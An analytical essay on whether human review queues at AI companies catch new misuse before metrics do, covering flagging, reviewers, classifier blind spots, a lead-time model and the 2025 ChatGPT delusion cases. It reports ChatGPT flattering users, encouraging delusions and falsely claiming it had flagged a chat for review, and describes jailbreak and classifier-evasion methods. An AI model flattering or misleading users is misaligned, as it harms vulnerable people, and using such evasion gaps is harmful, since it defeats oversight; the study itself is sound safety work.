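# Human review queues as early warning of new misuse of AI models

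## How conversations with AI models come to be read by people

Companies that run AI chatbots, including OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, pay people to read some of what users type into them. Software picks out many of these conversations, and users and outsiders report others. The conversations go into a list called the review queue. A reviewer, who is either employed by the company or hired through a contractor, then opens each one and decides whether the user broke the company's rules.

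Companies set up human review queues to enforce rules, but reviewers who read flagged chats all day may also come across misuse that nobody at the company had planned for, such as a new trick for getting forbidden answers or an unfamiliar scam. If they notice it early, the queue also serves as a warning system. It is far from clear that this happens in practice, because companies also track many metrics, and these may change before reviewers notice anything new.

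### From a message to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, describes in detail how conversations come to be read by people, and deals mainly with violence. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT, over several evenings, when a city councillor leaves the office, which door the councillor uses, and how long the police would take to get there.

Software scans the messages first. OpenAI uses blocklists, language models that reason about the content, and hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. It also uses classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories. One that it ran in 2024 checked text and images for categories including harassment, self-harm, violence and sexual content involving minors, according to OpenAI's 2024 report under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires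 online services to publish how they moderate content. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and runs several at once, each for one type of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

If a classifier rates the councillor conversation above a threshold for violence that the company sets, the software attaches a flag that sends the conversation towards review. The rating can be wrong. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was.

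People can also flag conversations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports and notices from outsiders alongside automated detection. In a small test for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the campaign group reported 20 harmful replies from a 13-year-old user's account in September 2025 and received one answer within two weeks. OpenAI staff may have read the other 19 reports without answering.

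A trained reviewer then opens the flagged conversation. OpenAI limits how much of a user's information reviewers can see, but they can read the conversation around the flagged message and look at the user's behaviour over time. They do this because automated systems can pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The questions about the councillor could raise the same flag whether they came from a novelist, a local reporter or a stalker.

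The reviewer compares the conversation with the usage policy, the company's rules on what people may do with its models. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in the version in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit threats and intimidation. If the reviewer finds no violation, or little risk, the review ends. If the user has broken a rule that carries a ban, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. If the conversation points to serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. Few cases reach this stage, and OpenAI notifies the police only of an imminent and credible risk to others.

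All of these outcomes concern a single user. OpenAI says it also improves its detection and review process in response to "observed usage" and emerging risks, but it does not describe a way for reviewers to report that the same odd request has appeared in several unrelated accounts.

### The people who read

OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors open users' content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out of the last. The company logs every access. Quite different people read the same sort of text for these reasons, and they differ in how much they see and what they may do about it.

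Outsourced moderators do some of the routine reading. In a June 2026 list of subcontractors, OpenAI names TaskUs and Accenture as moderators of content from ChatGPT Business and from its API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. A third firm, Cinder, supplies the review platform. OpenAI may send these firms samples of the content that its models have flagged, so their moderators don't see content that the models did not flag. The platform keeps each sample only during the review.

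OpenAI says that these moderators assist in its review and enforcement, but does not specify what they may decide. Its report for 2024 gives some idea of the process. Human agents trained on the usage policy typically judged individual violations, while an automated system counted them for each account and sent warnings. Users could lose their accounts for repeated violations. Internal experts regularly checked the agents' work and gave extra training where they found patterns of error. This is a sensible way to get consistent decisions. But it also means that the company assesses agents on how well they apply the existing policy, so pointing out a gap in that policy would presumably not count in an agent's favor.

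Conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone go to reviewers with more authority. In August 2025, OpenAI described them as a small team who know the usage policy and can ban accounts themselves. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, however, describes a "tiny group" that has millions of messages to trawl through and "cannot keep up".

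Investigators instead follow one actor or one pattern across many accounts and into outside sources. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity and monitor hacker forums. They reconstruct what the actor did and, where the evidence allows, identify the actor. Then they ban the accounts and use what they learned to change classifiers and policies. In 2024, OpenAI had investigators searching particular services for particular harms, such as fraud, because it said it could not predict every abusive use of its technology.

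Investigators thus have the widest view of any of these readers and the most direct influence on the defences. Anthropic's mention of enforcement staff as a source of leads is the most interesting detail in its description for early warning. It is public evidence that an observation made during routine enforcement can reach an investigator, though Anthropic does not say how often this happens.

Finally, contractors read chats to improve the model. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of them. They can see whole conversations, without usernames, and they rate the model's reply rather than judging the user. OpenAI was already using outside labour to shape ChatGPT in its early days, as TIME reported in January 2023 in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*.

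### What the companies count

A metric is a number that a company tracks over time, such as flags per day. If a classifier flags about 400 conversations a day as possible fraud for a month, and the count then rises to 900, someone should find out why. The refusal rate is the share of requests of a certain kind that the model declines. Test scores come from running the model on prepared prompts or scenarios and grading its replies. For example, OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave poor replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than the older 4o. User ratings are the thumbs up or down that people give to a reply. Companies also count bans, appeals and reports to authorities.

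According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports, about 700 a day, in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects reports of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI made far fewer referrals to the police, a little over 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline for comparison.

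Besides lacking a baseline, such figures can change for several reasons. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, more than sixteen times as many. Abuse or the number of users may have grown, or the company may have become better at catching people. Anthropic also described the grounds for bans differently. In 2025 it mentioned only breaches of its usage policy, and in 2026 it added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on where it offers Claude. Successful appeals rose from about 3 in every 100 in the second half of 2025, based on Anthropic's figures, to about 11 in every 100 in the first half of 2026. Perhaps more of the bans were mistakes, or perhaps the company became more willing to reverse them. The totals don't show which explanations are right, but someone who had read a few hundred of the cases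 could probably tell.

A large number of reports can also mostly involve the most familiar kind of misuse. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 came from hash-matching, which finds only copies of images already in a database. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown images.

Published figures sometimes omit the reviewer's judgement. OpenAI sorts the user reports in its 2025 figures by the category the user picked. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that reviewers sometimes found that the content broke a different rule and acted under that one. Anyone looking for a new problem in that table would therefore see only what users had suspected.

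### When a queue gives early warning

Review queues provide early warning only if the people who read flagged conversations notice a new problem before it would have shown up in the company's metrics, and if somebody can act on what they noticed.

To give early warning, a reviewer has to recognize that a misuse is new. A reviewer who bans a user for fraud without seeing that the fraud is of a new kind has enforced the policy but given no warning. The reviewer also has to notice it before a metric crosses a set limit or looks strange enough for someone to investigate. The observation then has to reach someone who can change a classifier, close a group of accounts or hold back a feature.

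Lead time is how much earlier a person noticed a problem than a metric would have raised the alarm. Suppose a reviewer notes an unusual kind of fraud on 3 March, and the count of fraud flags would have crossed its limit on 17 March. The lead time is 14 days. If the reviewer had not noticed the fraud until 20 March, the lead time would be minus three days, and the review would not have made the warning any earlier.

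This is hard to measure. If the company acts on the reviewer's remark on 4 March and the fraud stops, the flag count never climbs, and nobody can observe when the alarm would have come. Someone has to estimate that date, for example from how fast the flags were growing, and a company that wants to make its reviewers look good could choose a later one. The review queue and the flag count also both depend on flags, so a scheme that no classifier flags is missing from both unless a user or an outsider reports it.

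Such a warning could concern three sorts of problem. One is a new jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. A user who cannot get a recipe for a poison might ask for a play scene in which a chemist teaches it to an apprentice. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions role-play as one way to disguise such requests. OpenAI's usage policy forbids "circumventing our safeguards", which gives its reviewers a rule that covers jailbreaks.

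Another is a new pattern of abuse, meaning misuse that recurs across conversations or accounts. For example, forty accounts might each ask for a translation of the same affectionate letter, which is harmless as a single request but looks like a romance scam when the forty are seen together. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example of misuse that may look like a violation only in aggregate.

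The last is a capability surprise, an ability or behaviour of a released model that testing before release did not show. Anthropic avoided one with its computer use tool. Tests before launch showed that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, and the company built new detection methods before releasing it. OpenAI may have had one. It said in August 2025 that it had "learned over time" that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in very long conversations, but did not explain whether it learned this from a person reading conversations or from a metric. A capability surprise does not have to involve a broken rule. When it doesn't, a classifier may have nothing to flag, and a reviewer would find it only by luck, in a conversation queued for another reason.

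## What makes misuse new, and why measurements can miss it

Whether a metric gives warning of a problem depends on what is new about the problem. Sometimes only the instance is new, as when a user asks ChatGPT for an email that imitates a bank and requests a password. If a thousand more people ask for such emails next week, the company's count of fraud flags rises, and reviewers add little to the warning. Strictly speaking, this isn't novel misuse, because the existing categories describe it.

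People can also do a known harm by a new method. Someone might ask for the bank email as a training exercise for bank staff, or request it one harmless sentence at a time. A classifier that checks only users' requests may then miss it. If many fraudsters switch to the new method, the number of fraud flags may even fall, which could be mistaken for a drop in fraud. A classifier that checks the model's replies has a better chance of catching the email, because the finished text still reads like fraud. Tests can miss new methods too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 96% to 98% of the time, depending on the type of harm, when the company inserted a known jailbreak into requests that the model should refuse. Those scores would not reflect a jailbreak invented later until someone added it to the test.

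Some harms fit no existing category, so the company has no rule, classifier or test for them, and they can't change any flag count. More general metrics, such as hours of use, user ratings or complaints to support, might change, but they don't show what is wrong, and they may move in the direction the company wants. For example, a chatbot that tells lonely people they are geniuses could well raise both daily use and ratings.

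Finally, a new ability can make a harm possible. If a chatbot learns to operate a computer and people use it to send spam, the existing spam count may rise, provided that the classifiers cover the new feature. If the harm fits no existing rule, the company has little more than usage figures for the feature. A company can also easily blame the wrong ability. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that in 2024 outside testers of ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI and researchers at MIT then studied whether the voice affected users' emotional well-being. They found that the voice made no difference and that the people who used ChatGPT the most fared worst.

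### The argument for reviewers

The argument that people can notice new misuse first has three premises:

- Metrics count only what somebody has defined.
- Some misuse has no definition yet.
- A person who reads the whole text can notice something that no label covers.

If all three are true, a person can notice some misuse before any metric moves.

Flag counts and test scores count only what somebody has defined, but software can also look for trouble without a list of harms. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models look for past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. The models also grouped the failures by theme. In one failure,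 ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with much the same offer, which was harmless once but annoying by the eighth time.

This weakens the argument for reviewers, though less for catching misuse than for catching a model's own mistakes. The search still starts from one predefined signal, a worsening mood, and a fraudster who gets what they want has no reason to be upset. The software did pick up one possible romance scam, which Sheahan called "a fortunate catch", but only because the user mentioned their own distress in messages asking another person for money.

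Some misuse almost certainly has no definition yet. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests, almost three years after it released ChatGPT. But employees may discuss a harm for years before anyone writes a rule for it or builds a way to count it, so some of them may already know about a harm that has no category.

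The premise about reading the whole text is the weakest, because reviewers rarely see everything that matters. In the earlier example of forty accounts with the same love letter, a reviewer who opens only one request finds nothing odd. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the study OpenAI ran with MIT, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) warn that harm from repeated use may not occur within any single conversation, and may not be visible from the conversations at all.

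The main objection is that the argument assumes that a reviewer sees the conversation. Reviewers usually see what a classifier has flagged, and the classifier looks for harms that somebody has defined. So a conversation with a new kind of harm reaches them only if it resembles a known kind, it contains something else the classifier flags, or a user or outsider reports it. Otherwise reviewers miss the new harm, just as the metrics do.

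### Errors that classifiers make with high confidence

A classifier usually gives a confidence score with each label, such as 0.97 for "fraud". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls a classifier's low-confidence errors "known unknowns" and its high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". In the paper's example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using only black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour alone separates these animals, so the classifier labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

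Companies can save labour by asking people to check only the items a model is uncertain about. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a photo that may show a cat, which a person checks only if the model is uncertain.

Suppose a company automatically closes accounts that its fraud classifier scores above 0.95, sends those scoring from 0.4 to 0.95 to reviewers, and ignores the rest. A new scam that looks like ordinary business correspondence scores 0.03, so no reviewer reads it. The company retrains the classifier on reviewers' corrections in the middle range, and its measured accuracy improves, but the scam still scores 0.03. Wrongful automatic closures tend to come to light because the banned users can appeal, but a scammer whom the classifier missed won't report the mistake. OpenAI's queue differs in that it takes in conversations that score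 above a threshold, but low-scoring conversations go unread there too.

People could find missed misuse by reading a random sample of everything, but finding rare cases this way takes a lot of reading. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of hate speech, which appears on less than 0.1% of web pages. A random sample of 20,000 pages would include about 20 with hate speech, and a classifier that labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless pages correctly would miss one of them. To find it, people would have to read all 20,000 pages, including about 1,000 harmless ones that the classifier had labelled hateful. Sampling chats would be no easier, since OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about one ChatGPT message in 10,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

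Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to hunt for the errors. They had two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, meant to keep advertisements off such pages. Workers recruited online submitted addresses of pages they expected a classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error, with higher payments when the classifier had been more confident. Other people checked the submissions. In an early version, workers mostly sent harmless pages that the classifier had labelled hateful, because these were easier to find, so the researchers made the search for missed hate speech a separate task.

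For comparison, student interns checked a sample of pages spread evenly over the classifier's range of confidence. For adult content, the classifier was wrong on 16% of the sampled pages and on more than 25% of the pages from the game. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. The classifier had passed a quarter of the errors from the game as harmless with 100% confidence. The errors from the game also had enough in common for a new classifier to learn them, so they were not one-off cases. But a classifier trained on the errors from the game did poorly on those from the sample, and vice versa, which suggests that the two methods find different mistakes.

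This is good evidence that ordinary people can find what a classifier confidently misses. It is weaker evidence for review queues, because the workers had three advantages that a reviewer with a list of flagged chats lacks. They could search the whole web, they saw the classifier's answer at once, and they earned more for finding worse errors.

Lakkaraju and colleagues worked with items that a classifier had already labelled, which is closer to a company's position. Their method takes all the items that the classifier put in one class with a confidence above 0.65 and sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then draws one item from each group and asks a person for the correct label. In the test with photos, each item the classifier had labelled wrongly added 0.8 points, and each one it had labelled correctly subtracted 0.2 points for the person's time. After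 this first round, the method always draws from the group with the highest sum of its average points so far and a bonus that is larger for groups it has rarely tried. It therefore returns often to groups with many errors but still tries the others occasionally.

The researchers tested this on film reviews, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and 25,000 photos of cats and dogs. A person could check 20% of the items in question. In the photo test, where the training data again had only black dogs, the method kept drawing from a group of white chihuahuas until none were left, and selected fewer white cats. To see whether the groups were useful, the researchers used entropy to measure how widely the errors were spread across them. Entropy is zero when all errors fall into one group, and it was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. The full method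 also did better than checking the items with the lowest confidence.

This works only if errors cluster and the recorded features set them apart. Otherwise, as the researchers acknowledge, no method beats a blind search. A company could try it on conversations its classifiers pass as harmless. Reviewers would read a few from each group, then more from the groups where they found misuse. The drawback is that strangers would read chats that nothing had flagged.

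In both experiments, though, somebody already knew the right answer: the checkers knew what hate speech was, and anyone can recognize a white dog as a dog. The methods can therefore expose a new way of doing a known harm, but they were not designed to find a harm that has no category, because the person only has to say whether the label is correct.

### Users in distress in early 2025

Early in 2025, some ChatGPT users came to believe that they had made great discoveries or could talk to spirits, and ChatGPT encouraged them. The users themselves were harmed, so this was not misuse in the ordinary sense, but it is a well-documented case of a harm that an AI company was not looking for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

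One of the first signs came in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails. The senders wrote that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into the emails. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the newspaper that they alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

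At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own report for 2024, which lists self-harm among the categories of a classifier it ran. Perhaps the classifier labelled messages about self-harm, but nobody used the labels to find out how those users were doing. Even if someone had, a self-harm label would not fit a user who is delighted because they believe they have overturned physics.

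Some people at OpenAI had seen the danger long before. In 2020 the company's models powered Replika, an app for making chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the newspaper that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content", a rule that covers erotic chat but not users' dependence on a chatbot.

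OpenAI also had a way to measure part of the problem. Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers that use a language model to find emotional signs in chats. Five looked for broad themes such as loneliness and dependence, but not delusion. The other 20 looked for details, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading the text, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the signs. In May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its checks before release did not yet include its research on emotional reliance.

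Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later tried classifiers from this research on a real case. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, had talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours and come to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The transcript has over a million words, so a reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to finish it. Landymore reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Adler told Nolan (2025) that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (*An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

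Adler ran the classifiers after the event, and OpenAI had not said whether it used them on live conversations, so the results do not show that OpenAI ignored a warning. The percentages also lack a baseline. If the classifiers had also marked 80% of ChatGPT's messages in harmless chats as unwavering agreement, an alarm based on them would have been useless. Phang and colleagues presented their classifiers as a way to describe general patterns, not to judge individual conversations precisely. Adler's analysis makes it plausible that a metric could have caught this case, but does not show how many other users it would have flagged.

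OpenAI's support staff missed it as well. Brooks wrote to them repeatedly, described the psychological harm and included excerpts from the chats. Most of the answers were generic or irrelevant, such as advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him. According to Adler, the staff did not pass the case on to the trust and safety team. ChatGPT had meanwhile told Brooks that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. The support staff had only excerpts, but they also had Brooks's own account of the harm, and reviewers rarely get such an account from the person harmed.

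Users noticed the wider problem before any metric triggered an alarm, and they wrote to executives about it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees but mention no reviewer who raised it. The executives may have been better placed than reviewers to take the emails seriously, because they could order an inquiry and did not have to fit the emails into a category.

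OpenAI describes a process in which it first defines a problem and then measures it. On its new tests, OpenAI reported, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 27% of the mental health cases and 51% of the emotional reliance cases. The same version had scored 87% on the test for users who intend to harm themselves. Low scores on the new tests were to be expected, because OpenAI built them around cases that its models handled badly, but nobody could have predicted the weakness from the self-harm score.

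Defining a problem doesn't guarantee an accurate count of it. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, objected that this is at least ten times lower than the rate of these conditions in the general population, so either the software misses most cases or most people with these conditions don't show it in their messages. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counted possible emergencies in a single week, not diagnoses. Georgetown Law (2025) pointed out that the company had not explained why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. The figures therefore would not have shown whether ChatGPT was making some users' addictions worse that autumn.

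## Whether a reviewer will see a new pattern in time and recognise it

Whether a reviewer catches a new kind of misuse depends on exposure, the chance that a reviewer sees an instance of it, and recognition, the chance that a reviewer who reads the instance realises that it is new and matters. A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two combine and when reviewers would notice a new pattern before a flag count would reveal it.

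### Reviewers against a flag count

Suppose a new scam adds L flags a day to those a company's classifiers already produce. Reviewers read a randomly chosen share p of all flags, and have a chance r of recognising the scam each time they read one of its flags. On average, they read Lp of the scam's flags a day and recognise the scam in Lpr of them, so the average wait for the first recognition is 1/(Lpr) days.

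The company also compares its total number of flags with the number it expects. The total varies even without a scam. If flags arrive independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far a count typically differs from its average, is about √(bT) over T days. The scam adds LT flags in that time. If the company raises the alarm once the total is z standard deviations above the expected total, this happens when LT reaches z√(bT), after about z²b/L² days.

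Suppose a company gets 10,000 ordinary flags a day and its reviewers read 1% of all flags. If a scam adds 50 flags a day, reviewers see it about every other day, and if they recognise it in 20% of the instances they read, they recognise it about every tenth day. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the expected cumulative flag count would take 36 days to go off. By then the scam would have added 1,800 flags to an expected 360,000, which is three times the standard deviation of 600. Reviewers would therefore recognise the scam about 26 days before the alarm went off.

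| New flags a day | Reviewers' average wait | Flag count's wait | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 days | 225 days | 200 days |
| 50 | 10 days | 36 days | 26 days |
| 180 | 2.8 days | 2.8 days | none |
| 500 | 1 day | 0.36 days | minus 0.64 days |

If the scam produces ten times as many flags, reviewers notice it in a tenth of the time, and it shows up in the flag count in a hundredth of the time. The two times are equal when L equals z²bpr, which is 180 flags a day here. So metrics reveal a new pattern before reviewers do only when it is common.

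Even when reviewers are the first to find a rare pattern, they may take a long time to find it. On average, about 1/(pr), or 500, of its flags arrive before a reviewer first recognises it, however fast they arrive. At one flag a day, that takes 500 days. If the classifier flags only one in twenty of the scam's conversations, about 10,000 conversations happen in that time. That might be tolerable for a scam that wastes people's time, but not for attempts to make a weapon.

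If the classifiers flag none of the conversations, L is zero and both waits are infinite. OpenAI was close to this position in early 2025, when it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Hiring more reviewers to read the same flags would hardly have helped.

Detecting a scam from the flag count would take longer than in the model, because real counts also change with the day of the week, product launches and updates to the classifiers. If the daily standard deviation is 300 instead of 100, detection takes nine times as long, or 324 days for a scam with 50 flags a day. The company would also have to guess when to start adding up the flags.

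But a company can make the metric much faster by watching many narrow counts as well as the total. Suppose all the scam's flags fall into a category that normally gets 100 flags a day. The count for that category would cross its limit in about nine hours, and reviewers would be faster than the metric only for patterns with fewer than two flags a day. However, novel misuse has no category of its own, so its flags may be scattered over fraud, spam and harassment. Adding more counts also produces more false alarms. A company that checks 1,000 counts every day at three standard deviations should expect more than one alarm a day by chance.

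After a count signals a problem, someone still has to read the conversations to find the cause, whereas a reviewer who recognises the scam already knows roughly what it is.

### Why reviewers need to pool what they notice

A company is unlikely to change a classifier because one reviewer found one chat odd. Suppose it wants three recognised sightings first. At 50 new flags a day, if all reviewers record their sightings in a shared log, they will reach three after 30 days on average. That is six days sooner than the flag count, compared with 26 days sooner for a single sighting. When three sightings are required, reviewers are earlier than the flag count only for patterns with fewer than 60 flags a day.

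Without the shared log, the reviewers would almost certainly notice the scam later than the flag count would. If 20 reviewers divide the reading equally, each one recognises the scam 0.15 times on average in 30 days. The number of recognitions follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events. The chance that a given reviewer has at least three is 1 − e^(−0.15) × (1 + 0.15 + 0.15²/2), or about 0.05%. The chance that any of the 20 has at least three by day 30 is about 1%, compared with 58% for the shared log. That chance reaches 50% after about 140 days, more than three months after the flag count would have raised the alarm.

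A log also collects mistakes. If reviewers wrongly note something new in 2% of the ordinary chats they read, they add two false notes a day, while the scam leads to one true note every ten days. Anyone who followed up each note separately would find that 20 out of 21 were false. Waiting for three similar notes removes most of the mistakes, because false notes are less likely to resemble each other, but some would remain. If the 60 false notes in a month fell at random across 100 equally likely themes, about two themes would collect three or more notes by chance.

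### How much of the queue people can read

A company can raise p, the share of flags that reviewers read, by hiring. If the number of flags stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers halves the average wait before one of them sees the scam. But a new classifier can lower p. If it doubles the ordinary flags without catching more of the scam, the same staff read half as large a share, and the average wait rises from 10 days to 20. The time before the scam shows up in the flag count also doubles, from 36 days to 72.

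Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who studied Allan Brooks's conversations, told Fortune (2025) that people still hope there are "humans watching the system and catching the worst edge cases". The number of users makes this hard. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI estimated in autumn 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for The Observer, so the estimate amounts to 1.2 million people a week. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each person and worked eight hours a day, OpenAI would need about 3,600 of them on duty every day for this category alone.

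OpenAI may not send all these conversations to human reviewers, but the calculation makes the Pulitzer Center report easier to believe when it describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the messages it has to read. Sarah, one of the people in that report, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living, and the calculation allowed only ten minutes for each person. Language models can read far more, and OpenAI has used them to review millions of conversations, but p includes only what people read.

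New safety features can give reviewers more to read. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users name a trusted contact, such as a close friend. Connecticut Public (2026) reported that if ChatGPT then detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, it encourages the user to contact that person and alerts a team at OpenAI. The team therefore reads more troubled conversations and is more likely to see new problems that resemble self-harm. If the same team also reads other flags and doesn't grow, it is less likely to see other kinds of new problems.

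How soon reviewers recognise a new pattern also depends on the order in which they read flags. In the model they read flags at random, but a company with too few reviewers would sensibly start with the flags that look most dangerous. If a severe new pattern adds only one flag a day and reviewers read every flag of that severity, they recognise it after five days on average instead of 500. They may never reach a new scam that looks mild. The company could reserve ten of its 100 daily readings for random flags, but reviewers would then need 100 days on average to recognise a mild scam with 50 flags a day, compared with 36 days for the flag count.

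Privacy rules limit what reviewers can read and what they can infer from it. The contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies in Project Lily don't see usernames, so if the same love letter comes up three times, they can't easily tell whether it came from one account or three. A filter also removes personal information before the contractors read the chats. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI says the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. Those misses are bad for privacy, but the filter can also make a scam harder to spot when it works, because a bank account number that appears in forty chats may be the best evidence that the chats belong together.

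The contractors do get some context from a summary of the user's memories, the details ChatGPT has stored about that person. Constantin reports that the summary sometimes shows what the user has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. A contractor might learn from it that someone asking for an affectionate letter has asked for many others.

Contractors on Project Lily could also see misuse that classifiers do not flag, if OpenAI picks the chats without regard to flags. If 300 contractors each read 50 conversations a day out of 500 million, a new scam that accounted for 5,000 of the 500 million, none of them flagged, would come up about once a week. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations would never see it. If the contractors recognised the scam one time in five, the first recognition would take 33 days on average.

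There are two reasons to expect less from the contractors than this. First, the internal documents that Cox saw show them training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human-like. They focus on the chatbot's behaviour, so they have nothing to correct when a scammer gets a polite and accurate translation. Second, OpenAI's users can opt out of this review, and Constantin reports that Anthropic uses human review to improve its models only for users who have opted in, which a scammer has little reason to do.

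More users may opt out once they know that contractors read their chats. According to Constantin, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that a company must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient could not identify them. The ruling doesn't ban contractors from reading chats, but it may leave them with a less typical selection if the people who opt out are those with the most to hide.

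Data retention also limits review, because reviewers can't read a conversation that the company has deleted. Anthropic requires queries to its Fable model to be kept for 30 days so that it can detect misuse, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. OpenAI also kept temporary chats and API output for 30 days, until a judge ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them, as Willison explains in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

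Thirty days is long enough for a reviewer to decide on a single flagged chat, but rare patterns can take longer to build up. In the model, 20 days pass on average between the first and third recognised sightings, and the gap is longer than 30 days in about one case in five. In those cases, the company would have deleted the first conversation before a reviewer recognised the third, unless someone had saved it.

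Storing conversations matters even more after a reviewer first recognises the scam, because colleagues can then search them for it instead of waiting for two more sightings. After ten days the classifiers have flagged about 500 instances, and a search might find several in an afternoon. The company could then have its three sightings on day 10 instead of day 30. If it keeps only the conversations that reviewers have already opened, a search would cover about five instances.

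If a business customer's contract says the AI company keeps none of the customer's data, reviewers can't go back to a conversation after it has ended. Software can still check messages as they pass through, but the person best placed to notice something new would then be an employee of the customer, not one of the AI company's reviewers.

OpenAI also plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's device (client-side encryption), so that not even OpenAI could read them. This would protect users from hackers and from lawyers who demand their chats. But reviewers would see none of those conversations unless OpenAI built a way for software to flag some and open them for review.

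Finally, people can avoid a company's reviewers by using another company's model, or one they run themselves. Mishcon de Reya warns that more sophisticated attackers may do this deliberately, so Anthropic's evidence probably understates what the most capable ones are doing. More staff and longer retention at one company can't fix this.

### Why reviewers may overlook what they read

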